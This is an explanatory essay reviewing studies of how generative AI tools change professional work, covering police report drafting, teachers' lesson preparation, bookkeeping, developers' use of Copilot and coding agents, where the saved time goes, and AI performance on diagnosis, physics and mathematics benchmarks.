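Officers' experiences varied widely. One with dyslexia described "huge" time savings and found it easier to build rapport with witnesses. Experienced officers and good writers reported smaller savings because they spent longer correcting the drafts. Complex cases were the hardest for ADA, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubted it would add much in simple ones such as shoplifting, where a template might work just as well.

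### Quality, and whether reports are peripheral

A tool that saves no time could still be worth having if it made reports better. Axon tested this by having 24 outside experts rate narratives, two experts to each, without knowing which had been written with Draft One. According to Adams and colleagues, the company found that the Draft One narratives had better terminology and coherence than the others, and similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

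The independent evidence is less favorable. In a later experiment by Adams and others, 92 police supervisors with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports rated 80 reports from a randomized trial. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization that opposes AI-written police reports, says 20 of them were drafted with Draft One. The supervisors couldn't tell which ones, and they approved about 22% of the reports in each group. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably between the groups, but they rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by enough to move an average report from the 50th percentile to the 36th.

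The accuracy result is only moderately convincing. Its p-value is 0.038, and the researchers looked at six qualities, so one result that strong could turn up by chance. The AI-assisted reports did score lower on all six, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. The equal approval rates are probably more useful to police chiefs. Adams and colleagues had hoped that Draft One might save time later because supervisors would send fewer reports back, but this experiment showed no sign of that.

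Mistakes in police reports can have serious consequences. Fradella and White describe an Australian test on a past case in which Draft One wrote that someone had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account that lawyers use to settle a case.

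Police reports are therefore peripheral only in the sense that they aren't central to officers' professional identity. A police chief in Lafayette, Indiana, says in Axon's article, "You join this job to make an impact, not to type reports." But the reports are nearly as important as core work, and choosing which facts to include takes some knowledge of what prosecutors have to prove.

### Lesson preparation

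In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-week trial in the summer term of 2024 with 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 English schools. The researchers randomly assigned whole schools to one of two groups, so that teachers in the same department would follow the same instructions. One group used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons and resources, and the other agreed to use no generative AI for this work.

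In the last five weeks of the trial, a typical teacher in the comparison group spent 81.5 minutes a week preparing these lessons, while a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes, or 31% less. A panel of experts reviewed samples of the teaching resources without knowing how the teachers had made them, and found no evidence of a difference in quality. The trial didn't test whether pupils learned as much.

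This is much better evidence than a vendor's testimonials. The Education Endowment Foundation co-funded the trial, and its summary, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, gives the result a high security rating, meaning the foundation considers it fairly trustworthy. The 31% figure may still be too high, for two reasons.

Teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries, while Manchester's times came from a computer log. People who know they are testing a time-saving tool may round their hours down, and the doctors and police officers described earlier were poor judges of how much time they had saved. The size of the saving is also a little odd, because Roy and colleagues found that teachers used ChatGPT for only a modest part of their planning, and less often as the trial went on.

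The trial compares using ChatGPT with using no AI at all, which wasn't quite normal working practice for the comparison group. Poet and Aston's *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* cites an August 2024 poll in which 57% of teachers said they had used AI for school work, so some teachers in the comparison group may have given up a tool they already relied on. A school that merely gave its teachers the guide would probably gain less than the trial suggests.

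Twenty-five minutes is also a small part of a teacher's week, less than 1% for someone who works 50 hours. But the trial covered only science lessons for two year groups, which were just part of most participants' timetables. A teacher who spent six hours a week on all her preparation and saved 31% of that would gain nearly two hours. It is unclear whether ChatGPT would help as much with other classes, such as those preparing for exams.

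Lesson planning is arguably core work. A teacher has to decide what the class should learn next, what the pupils are likely to misunderstand, and how to check whether they have understood. Some of the educators Anthropic interviewed refused to let AI write their lesson plans. But planning also includes tasks that need little of this judgement, such as writing ten quiz questions about photosynthesis.

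The teachers in the trial mostly used ChatGPT for one or two activities within a lesson, most commonly to write questions or quizzes and to find ideas for activities. Writing a quiz is a routine step within a core task, much like the standard code that Microsoft's developers wanted to delegate. Finding ideas is less clearly routine, since a good activity can make a lesson succeed. The trial is therefore evidence against the claim that AI adds value mainly at the periphery, unless "periphery" includes every part of core work that someone is happy to give up.

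Checking was probably easy in both cases. A science teacher can quickly see whether a question about photosynthesis is correct and suits her class. If she doesn't like an idea, she can ignore it and has lost only a minute. Police officers had less freedom, because Draft One wrote the whole narrative and they had to go through all of it.

### Bookkeeping

Of the three fields, accounting shows the largest apparent gains, but the evidence about what caused them is the weakest. For *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed data from 79 firms. AI users supported 55% more clients. They also spent less time on data entry, by about 8.5% of their working time (three and a half hours in a 40-hour week), and more on communication and quality assurance.

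In the firms' data, AI use was associated with a monthly close 7.5 days sooner. The monthly close means recording and reconciling a month's transactions to produce the firm's financial statements. An earlier close helps a business owner who wants to know whether she can afford to hire someone. However, the time to close measures how long she waits, so it doesn't show how many hours of work the accountants saved. Software that sorts transactions as they arrive could bring the close forward by a week just by preventing a pile-up at the end of the month.

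The time moved out of data entry can't explain the 55% on its own. By the formula used for doctors' notes, freeing 8.5% of the working week allows at most 9% more clients, and these accountants had already put that time into other tasks.

Suppose an accountant used to spend half her week on data entry, and now spends 41.5% on it while serving 55% more clients in the same hours. Her time on data entry per client has fallen by 46%. Her other work now takes up more of the week, but she spreads it over more clients, so each client gets 25% less of that time. AI might have made that work faster too, or the clients might be getting less attention.

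A simpler explanation is that the accountants who used AI already differed from those who didn't. They may have been more efficient, worked longer hours, or had smaller clients with simpler books. Busy accountants also have more reason to look for a tool that saves time, so having many clients may lead to using AI rather than result from it. The figure for the monthly close has a similar weakness, because a firm that buys new accounting software may tidy up its other procedures at the same time. An experiment that gave the software to randomly chosen accountants would settle much of this.

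Data entry is clearly peripheral for an accountant who advises clients, but for a bookkeeper it may be most of the job.

Accounting records also make some errors easy to find. If the software enters $530 for a payment of $350, the books won't match the bank statement. But if it files a $3,000 machine under office supplies, the totals still match even though the month's profit is wrong. To catch that error, someone has to know that the client bought a machine and that accountants usually spread its cost over several years.

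This may be why experience mattered in Choi and Xie's study. Checking data entry can take a lot of expertise, even though the entry itself takes little. Experienced accountants were better at catching the AI's errors and tended to step in when the software was uncertain, while less experienced ones more readily accepted its suggestions. An inexperienced accountant could therefore seem to save the most time by checking less, leaving a colleague to correct the books later.

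### When delegation pays

Three conditions seem to separate the successes from the failures: the AI's output is easy to check, the professional has little personal liability for the exact wording, and the information the AI needs is already in digital form. These conditions are inferred from comparing the professions, since none of the studies varied them.

| | Police reports | Lesson resources | Bookkeeping |
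|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of checking** | High: the officer compares the draft with memory or footage | Low: the teacher reads a quiz or an idea | Low for amounts, higher for categories |
| **Liability for wording** | High: the officer may have to defend it in court | Low | Low for wording, higher for the figures |
| **Information in digital form** | Partly: the audio, but not what the officer saw | Mostly: school science is well documented | Mostly: bank records and invoices |
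| **Result** | No saving detected in a randomized trial | 31% less time in a randomized trial | More clients and a faster close, cause unclear |

Doctors' notes fit reasonably well between police reports and lesson resources. A doctor's recording has the same gaps as a police officer's, but lawyers seldom argue over a doctor's exact words, and doctors usually write the note on the same day they see the patient. The time doctors save also falls between the savings for police reports and lesson resources.

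The pattern may have other explanations. The police times came from logs and the teachers' times from diaries, so some of the gap between the two professions could come from how time was measured. Teachers could also choose where to use ChatGPT, and officers might have saved some time too if they had used Draft One only for the reports they expected it to handle well.

The effort required for checking is probably the most basic of the three conditions, since the other two matter largely because they affect it. An officer who expects to be questioned about a report in court has to read every sentence, and when the recording is incomplete, she also has to look for omissions.

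Better AI models should help bookkeepers more than police officers. If a model classifies nearly every transaction correctly, the accountant has few errors to fix and can concentrate on the doubtful cases. A police report with no false sentences could still omit a bruise that nobody mentioned, and the officer would still have to read the report before signing it.

Adams suggests on the podcast that officers give the AI more material at the start, such as an outline, rough notes or a spoken account in their own words. The AI would then turn this into readable prose, and the officer would edit every sentence. Officers would save less typing, but the draft would contain more of what they saw. No trial has yet compared this with drafting straight from the camera's audio.

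## Where the saved time goes

Evidence that AI saves time on routine work, such as notes or lesson preparation, doesn't show that professionals spend more time on the work they trained to do, although vendors often promise that they will. A doctor who finishes her notes 24 minutes early can spend longer with her patients, but she can also see one more patient, take on a new task, or go home.

Reallocation is a change in how people divide their working time among tasks after they get a new tool. Saved time can go to more core work, more of the same output, new tasks or leisure, but only the first fulfills the promise of freeing professionals for core work. Reallocation is easy to confuse with extra output. Each additional patient requires a diagnosis, a note and a bill, so a doctor who fills her saved time with visits keeps about the same mix of work. Clinicians with AI scribes had slightly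 more visits, while accountants with AI moved time from data entry to communication and quality assurance.

### Developers with a free coding assistant

The most detailed evidence on reallocation comes from a study of AI that helped with core work. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied open-source software maintainers. Maintainers write code, but as a project becomes popular they also have to sort bug reports, handle user requests and review changes that strangers propose. Most of this happens on GitHub, which logs it. The researchers had weekly data on 187,489 developers from July 2022 to July 2024.

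GitHub Copilot, which went on general sale in June 2022, suggested code as a developer typed. It cost $10 a month, but GitHub gave it free to maintainers of projects that ranked high enough on an internal list. Developers didn't know how GitHub calculated the ranking or where the cut-off was, so those just above and just below it should have differed only in whether they had free access. Hoffmann and colleagues compared about 5,500 developers within 100 places of the cut-off.

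In the first year, coding's share of logged activity was 5.4 percentage points higher for developers with free access to Copilot, on a baseline of 43.4% (a 12% increase). Project management's share was 10.0 points lower, on a baseline of 40.2% (a 25% decrease). Copilot wrote code but did not manage projects, so the peripheral work shrank without being automated, whereas the usual promise is that AI will automate it. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, offers an economic explanation in *Beyond Productivity*, an MIT article by LaMontagne. He says that when core work gets easier, "people are going to do more of it".

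Coding gained only about half of the share that project management lost. Most of the rest went to minor activities, mainly "starring" other people's projects, which is similar to bookmarking them.

Hoffmann and colleagues identify two mechanisms. The first is that developers worked more on their own. Those with free access to Copilot uploaded more code directly and made slightly fewer formal proposals to change other people's projects. The projects they worked on had 17 fewer collaborators on average, against a baseline of 22. This drop was 79% before adjusting for differences such as account age, and 49% after. A developer who would have asked someone for help could now try Copilot's suggestion, which also saved time for whoever would have answered.

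The other mechanism is exploration. Developers with free access worked on 62% more projects that were new to them (44% after adjustment), encountered 19% more programming languages, and returned to familiar projects about 9% less. This shift may also have reduced project management, since a brand-new project has few users to report bugs.

Both shifts were larger for less established developers, presumably because they needed more help from other people before Copilot. Coding's share rose by 11.2 points among developers with newer GitHub accounts, compared with 2.5 points among those with older ones.

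The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Free access raised the share of developers who ever tried Copilot by only 6.1 percentage points, from 10% to about 16%. If these extra users accounted for the whole effect, each would have had to reduce project management by about 164 percentage points (10.0 divided by 0.061), which is impossible. Copilot may have changed the work of some teammates who never used it, but the two groups probably also differed in ways unrelated to Copilot.

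Another analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues supports this suspicion. It measures each group's change from the year before the launch, which removes lasting differences between the groups. Coding's share then rises by just 0.4 points and project management's falls by 1.1, which implies a rise of roughly 7 points and a fall of roughly 18 per extra user. Changes of that size are at least possible. The main estimates also shrank over time and settled at about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management, perhaps because more developers outside the cut-off got Copilot in other ways.

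LaMontagne writes that developers put the time they saved back into coding, but the logs record activities rather than hours, and nobody measured how much time developers saved or how long they spent coding. Almost half of Copilot use (45.5%) fell in weeks when the developer did nothing in public projects, so a lot of the work it helped with was private and the researchers couldn't see it.

### The two-task model

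Hoffmann and colleagues explain the shift with a simple model. A worker has a fixed amount of time and divides it between core work, *c*, and management, *m*. A unit of management costs one unit of time and a unit of core work costs *p*. The worker picks the combination she values most. Her choice depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily she swaps one kind of work for the other when their relative cost changes. Her best choice satisfies

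*c* / *m* = *B* · *p*^(−σ)

where *B* reflects how much she values core work relative to management. The time she spends on core work is *p* times *c*, so the ratio of core time to management time is

*pc* / *m* = *B* · *p*^(1−σ)

Suppose AI cuts the time needed for each unit of core work by 20%, so that *p* falls from 1 to 0.8. If σ is 1.5, the ratio of core to management time rises by about 12%, because 0.8^(−0.5) is 1.12. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by about 11%, because 0.8^(0.5) is 0.89. The table shows how the hours change for someone who used to split a 40-hour week evenly between the two.

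| σ | Hours of core work | Hours of management | Change in core output | Change in management output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.9 | 21.1 | +18% | +6% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | +25% | None |
| 1.5 | 21.1 | 18.9 | +32% | −6% |

The worker produces more core output in every row, but she spends more time on it only if σ is above 1. A σ above 1 would fit a maintainer who can let bug reports pile up while she writes a new feature, but not a doctor, who has to write a note for every patient. If AI sped up the doctor's examinations but not her notes, she would see more patients and spend more of the day writing.

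The same formula can also test the claim that automating peripheral work frees time for core work. If each management task takes 20% less time instead, the ratio of core to management time rises by 12% when σ is 0.5 and falls by 11% when σ is 1.5. The claim therefore holds in this model only when σ is below 1. Doctors' notes should meet this condition, because a doctor gains nothing by writing more notes than she has patients. Email may not, because people who can write emails faster may send more of them.

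The absolute number of project management activities fell among the developers Hoffmann and colleagues studied, which happens in the model only if σ is above 1. Hoffmann and colleagues infer the same from the falling share of project management, but that is weaker evidence. Their data count activities, and in the model the ratio of core to management activities rises whenever σ is above zero. With σ at 0.5, it would still rise by 12%.

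Even this isn't conclusive, because the model assumes that Copilot leaves management as necessary and as time-consuming as before. If Copilot solved problems that developers would otherwise have posted for others to deal with, some management work disappeared without anyone choosing to do less of it. The model also leaves out leisure, so all saved time has to go back into work.

### When AI took over email

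An experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is separate from GitHub Copilot and works inside software for email, meetings and documents, is closer to the usual promise. Researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 firms would get it and followed them for six months. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) consider the experiment's results alongside those from GitHub and conclude that access to AI doesn't automatically lead to reallocation.

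Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email, although few of them would call it core work. Access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who had access but didn't use it. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% who used it saved two hours a week. Workers seem to have handled about as much email as before, since access didn't noticeably change how many conversations they replied to.

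The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of other tasks. People spent as long in meetings as before and finished as many documents. But they gained about 1.4 hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, which would suit demanding work. How they used those blocks is unclear, because the data came from Microsoft's email, meeting and document software and can't distinguish concentrated work from leisure.

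Some of the time probably became leisure, since 0.3 of the 1.3 hours saved came from email outside regular working hours. This benefits workers, though vendors don't usually advertise it.

### Saved time as leisure

Suh and Oh (2026) asked directly about leisure in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Of these workers, 37.4% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and they reported how much time it had saved or added on each task. AI had cut these users' working time by 3.8% on average, but about half had saved hardly any.

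Suh and Oh also asked users how their output had changed. People who saved more time did not report larger gains in output (the correlation was 0.008). Leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent the saved time mainly on leisure. They think this is because many employers set fixed output quotas, so a person who finishes early has little reason to do more.

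The explanation is plausible, but leisure at work seems to have absorbed only part of the savings. In a 40-hour week, the 3.8% saving is about an hour and a half, while the 1.3-point rise in leisure is about half an hour. Output could also have risen despite the near-zero correlation, if everyone's rose by a similar amount. And people's estimates of their own time and output are too rough to rule out a modest relationship.

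Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output changed by the same amount. Someone who saved 10% of her time was on average about 0.4 points more satisfied, on a scale from −5 to 5, than someone who saved none.

With AI, the share of time workers spent on tasks they found fulfilling rose in some occupations and fell in others. One reason may be that AI saved a lot of time on work many professionals would want to keep. The largest reduction, 11.8%, was in problem-solving and data analysis, while handling customer complaints was among the few tasks that tended to take longer.

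Danish records suggest that workers don't go home much earlier. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys on chatbot use to official labor market data. The study found no effect on recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT and could rule out changes larger than 2%. Recorded hours don't measure how hard people work, so the data are compatible with more leisure on the job.

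### Why the results differ

Where the saved time goes depends heavily on who controls the schedule. A volunteer maintainer can ignore a discussion board for a month, and nobody can make her go back to it. An employee with a fixed quota can finish early and take a longer break. But volunteering can't fully explain the GitHub results, because developers who used a company email address changed their activity in much the same way as other developers.

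Employers can also decide in advance where the saved time will go. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Those with the AI system supervised it as it handled suitable chats, and handled the rest themselves. Alibaba paid workers by the number of chats, including those the AI handled, and counted both kinds equally toward a worker's load. Under such rules, workers who spend the saved time on a break give up pay they could have earned from more chats.

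How workers use saved time also depends on their colleagues. A person can change how she reads her email without asking anyone, but she can't shorten a weekly meeting alone. The workers in the Microsoft 365 experiment mainly changed what they could change by themselves. Those with more close colleagues on Copilot showed no clear extra shift, but even in that group, on average only 37% of close colleagues had it. Such partial adoption is probably still common. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

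Large gains may require a whole team to reorganize. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) cites an August 2026 McKinsey study of software organizations, in which 25% reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% reported that it had declined. Those with the largest improvements most often credited a redesign of their workflow, which usually included changes to people's roles. Successful organizations may be quicker to redesign their workflows anyway, but the new roles probably made some difference.

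Finally, saved time can go to core work only if somebody wants more of it. Software projects usually have a long list of features that nobody has had time to build, and the Microsoft developers described earlier wanted to spend nearly twice as much of their week coding. But a tax accountant in a small town may have no more clients to advise. If AI does her data entry, she can call her existing clients more often, but at some point they won't want more calls.

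### Prompting, checking and repairing

Some of the saved time goes to work that didn't exist before. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and found that chatbots were creating new job tasks. These include generating content, overseeing AI and integrating it into the workplace, according to their 2026 paper.

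*Generative AI & Changing Work* (Law and Varanasi, 2025) reviewed 23 mostly qualitative studies covering 18 occupations. Many professionals did delegate peripheral tasks and turn to core ones, but they also took on what Law and Varanasi call "AI managerial labor", the work of overseeing AI and refining its output. One fact-checker had set up a system that fed ChatGPT the top 200 headlines from a list of websites and emailed a summary every six hours. This spared people a tedious search, but someone had to build the system and someone still has to read four emails a day.

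For software engineers, the new work of supervising AI can take up much of the job. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 95 answered both times. Participants reported spending less time on most development tasks, with 82% spending less on writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose that part of this time went to "supervisory engineering work": directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The engineers consistently felt more productive, but found it harder to stay absorbed in their work, and their mental load got worse.

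Supervising AI could count as either core or peripheral work. Checking code is core in the sense that it takes an engineer's expertise, but it may well be peripheral to how engineers see their job, because many chose it to build things. An engineer who replaces three hours of writing code with two hours of checking it saves an hour but may still feel that she has lost part of her job.

AI can change how people spend time on a task without reducing the total. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI spent as long on a learning task as students without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more editing, probably because they were revising what the AI had written.

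People also have to deal with AI output they never asked for. Engineers surveyed for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reported how much time their own tools had saved, but that figure leaves out the time they spent on other people's AI output. Of the 299 who answered a separate question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. Some of it may not have been AI-generated, and bad writing by a human takes time to deal with too. Still, as with accountants who check too little, the time one person saves can mean extra work for a colleague.

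### Work intensification

People can also use up the time they save by attempting more. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of UC Berkeley studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye observed people at work, and the two conducted more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that AI made the work more intense.

Employees took on tasks that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they lost some of the natural breaks in their day. They also multitasked, for example by running an AI process in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Managers often hadn't asked for any of this. At the time, people described momentum and new abilities, but looking back, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

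Ye worries that the extra effort will become the new standard. If an analyst produces three reports a week instead of two because she is excited about a new tool, her manager may soon expect three. She then has to keep up that pace after her excitement fades. Ye expects constant switching and too little rest to lead to more mistakes.

This study covered one technology company and had no comparison group. The Microsoft 365 experiment found the opposite in one respect, since email outside regular hours fell. The two results are compatible if AI intensifies work mainly where people can choose to take on more of it, such as building prototypes, rather than where the amount of work is limited, such as answering email.

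In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of technical workers who used AI agents said the agents had increased their mental load, and 51% said it had gone down. People whose load had fallen could still be working longer hours, so these answers don't show whether their work had intensified overall.

### Coding agents

GitHub Copilot completed lines of code in 2022, and Microsoft 365 Copilot helped people with single emails. Coding agents carry out whole tasks, often working for a long time without supervision. Kewenig and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect people to reallocate their time differently. When AI helps with small pieces of work, people shift time between tasks they already had, such as coding and managing a project, but when it makes the entire product, they shift from producing to setting goals, planning and evaluating.

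Ververs and colleagues compared a 2026 survey of developers with blog posts that four well-known developers wrote about using agents in 2025. These early adopters decided what the software should do and how to structure it. They also had new tasks, such as choosing what information an agent should see and building a safe environment for it to run in. By 2026 agents were involved in much more of the work, though developers remained accountable for the result.

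Like Copilot before them, agents seem to encourage exploration. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 74 engineers described in their own words what they valued most about their agent. Speed on their usual tasks came up in 31% of answers and work in unfamiliar code or technologies in 30%. Another 24% mentioned exploration and a wider range of tasks worth attempting. One engineer wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try". Time spent on such experiments won't show up as a saving, because nobody would have done the work without the agent.

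Agents have greatly increased the amount of code people produce, but the increase in software that reaches users is much smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools. Code-completion tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

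MIT Sloan attributes the shortfall to later stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. The study estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that neither easily replaces the other. As AI makes coding faster, the human stages therefore take up a growing share of the total effort. A developer whose agent writes four times as much code may spend most of her saved time reading it.

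## When AI does the core work

Coding is core work for software developers, and AI agents now do much of it. This conflicts with the usual argument for using AI mainly on peripheral work, which is that core work is too hard for it. That was reasonable to believe about most professions in 2025. By late 2026, AI could do some core tasks in medicine, physics, mathematics and software as well as experts or better, though most of the evidence comes from tests rather than ordinary practice.

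### The case in 2025

The best evidence for the older view came from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed 246 coding tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, which tries to reproduce most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. Someone who maintains software like that knows a lot about it that the AI tools of the time probably couldn't learn from the code.

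METR (2025) worried that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools weren't capable or useful in general. Its other research had shown that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true, because an AI system may handle a self-contained task well and still slow down an expert who already knows what to change.

Researchers in other fields also saw AI as a helper. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 helped him with a proof in quantum computing theory (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its first answer was wrong, but Aaronson explained why, much as he would with a graduate student, and after a few rounds it produced something useful. He thought AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good. Most of the scientists Anthropic interviewed that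 year were also wary of relying on AI for their main work.

### Diagnosis

Diagnosis was already an exception. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system, or a doctor typing into a chat window, can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals findings only on request. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was off track. Another model scores the final diagnosis, and its scores mostly agreed with physicians' scores.

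MAI-DxO has a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. The model on its own fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan, and reached the wrong answer after spending $3,431. The panel considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the right diagnosis for $795.

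In 2025, the most accurate version of the system got 85.5% of cases right, while 21 generalist doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, which would be unusual when treating a patient with a case this hard.

A fairer comparison appeared in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The emergency result matters more for everyday medicine because medical journals choose cases that are difficult and instructive.

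The simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis hard. The Gatekeeper reports examination findings in clinical language, so in effect someone has already pressed on the patient's abdomen and recognized what they felt. All the patients in the journal cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The doctors also worked alone, though in practice a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist.

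A correct answer in a simulation also does not show that patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess the same patients independently.

Evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion but is also limited. M3 Global Research describes a Harvard study that tested an older model, OpenAI's o1-preview, on material including the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. The model's answers included the right diagnosis, or something close to it, about 80% of the time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to the claim that AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. The model had given a second opinion based on records and had not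 had to manage a patient as events unfolded.

AI may also be better at the end of a diagnosis than at the beginning. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases in 2025. All the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at the earlier step of listing which conditions could explain the symptoms. A doctor who overlooks a condition at that stage may never order the test that would reveal it. MAI-DxO's panel is designed to prevent this kind of mistake, and it raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 percentage points.

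### Physics, mathematics and the choice of experiments

Physicists value the ability to do hard calculations, and students spend years learning it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with answers that are easy to verify and hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but physicists in neighboring specialties would need much longer. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about a five-dimensional relative of a black hole. Solving it took a co-author of the original paper about a day.

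OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts rechecked and found mistakes in their own solutions. Without internet access, Astra solved 46. Weaker systems did much worse, and two used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem.

These problems mostly extend existing results with known techniques, and some of the experts had used AI to solve them, so the answers may have leaked. Each system also attempted the set only once, and a correct number doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, includes 43 problems that require redoing a derivation under changed theoretical conditions. The remaining failures there involved missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

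Research also requires deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert, from a pool of 24 with at least two per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with 2.3 times the computing efficiency (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

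Jaffe and Sherburn gave the model its research problem, though, and judging which problems deserve attention is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 77%. The benchmark rewards agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose points, but this seems unlikely to explain much of the gap in August 2026.

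Some mathematical research has nonetheless moved well past the limit Aaronson described. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had "solved ten major open problems", including several of broad interest across mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. They could hardly have corrected the AI as Aaronson corrected GPT-5.

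Mathematicians disagree about what this means for them. A reporter for Understanding AI spoke with more than 20 of them in Philadelphia that summer, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. A fair number had found AI helpful in their research, though only in limited ways, and expected it to keep complementing human mathematicians. Others thought it might eventually become better than people at every mathematical task. A tenured professor can probably welcome such an AI more easily than a postdoc who needs to prove theorems to get a job.

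### Software after the METR trial

When METR began updating its trial in August 2025, it had trouble finding developers who would still work without AI. The update covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time when they could use AI (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, and METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit.

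Developers weakened the study by keeping out the tasks best suited to AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

Such choices can hide almost the whole effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. With AI, her total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If she withholds the two long tasks, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

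Developers' enthusiasm is weak evidence on its own, because doctors and police officers overestimated how much time AI saved them. Still, some developers declined paid work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. A pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also put some people off, but those who declined because of the limit on AI presumably get something out of using it, even if it is only a more pleasant day.

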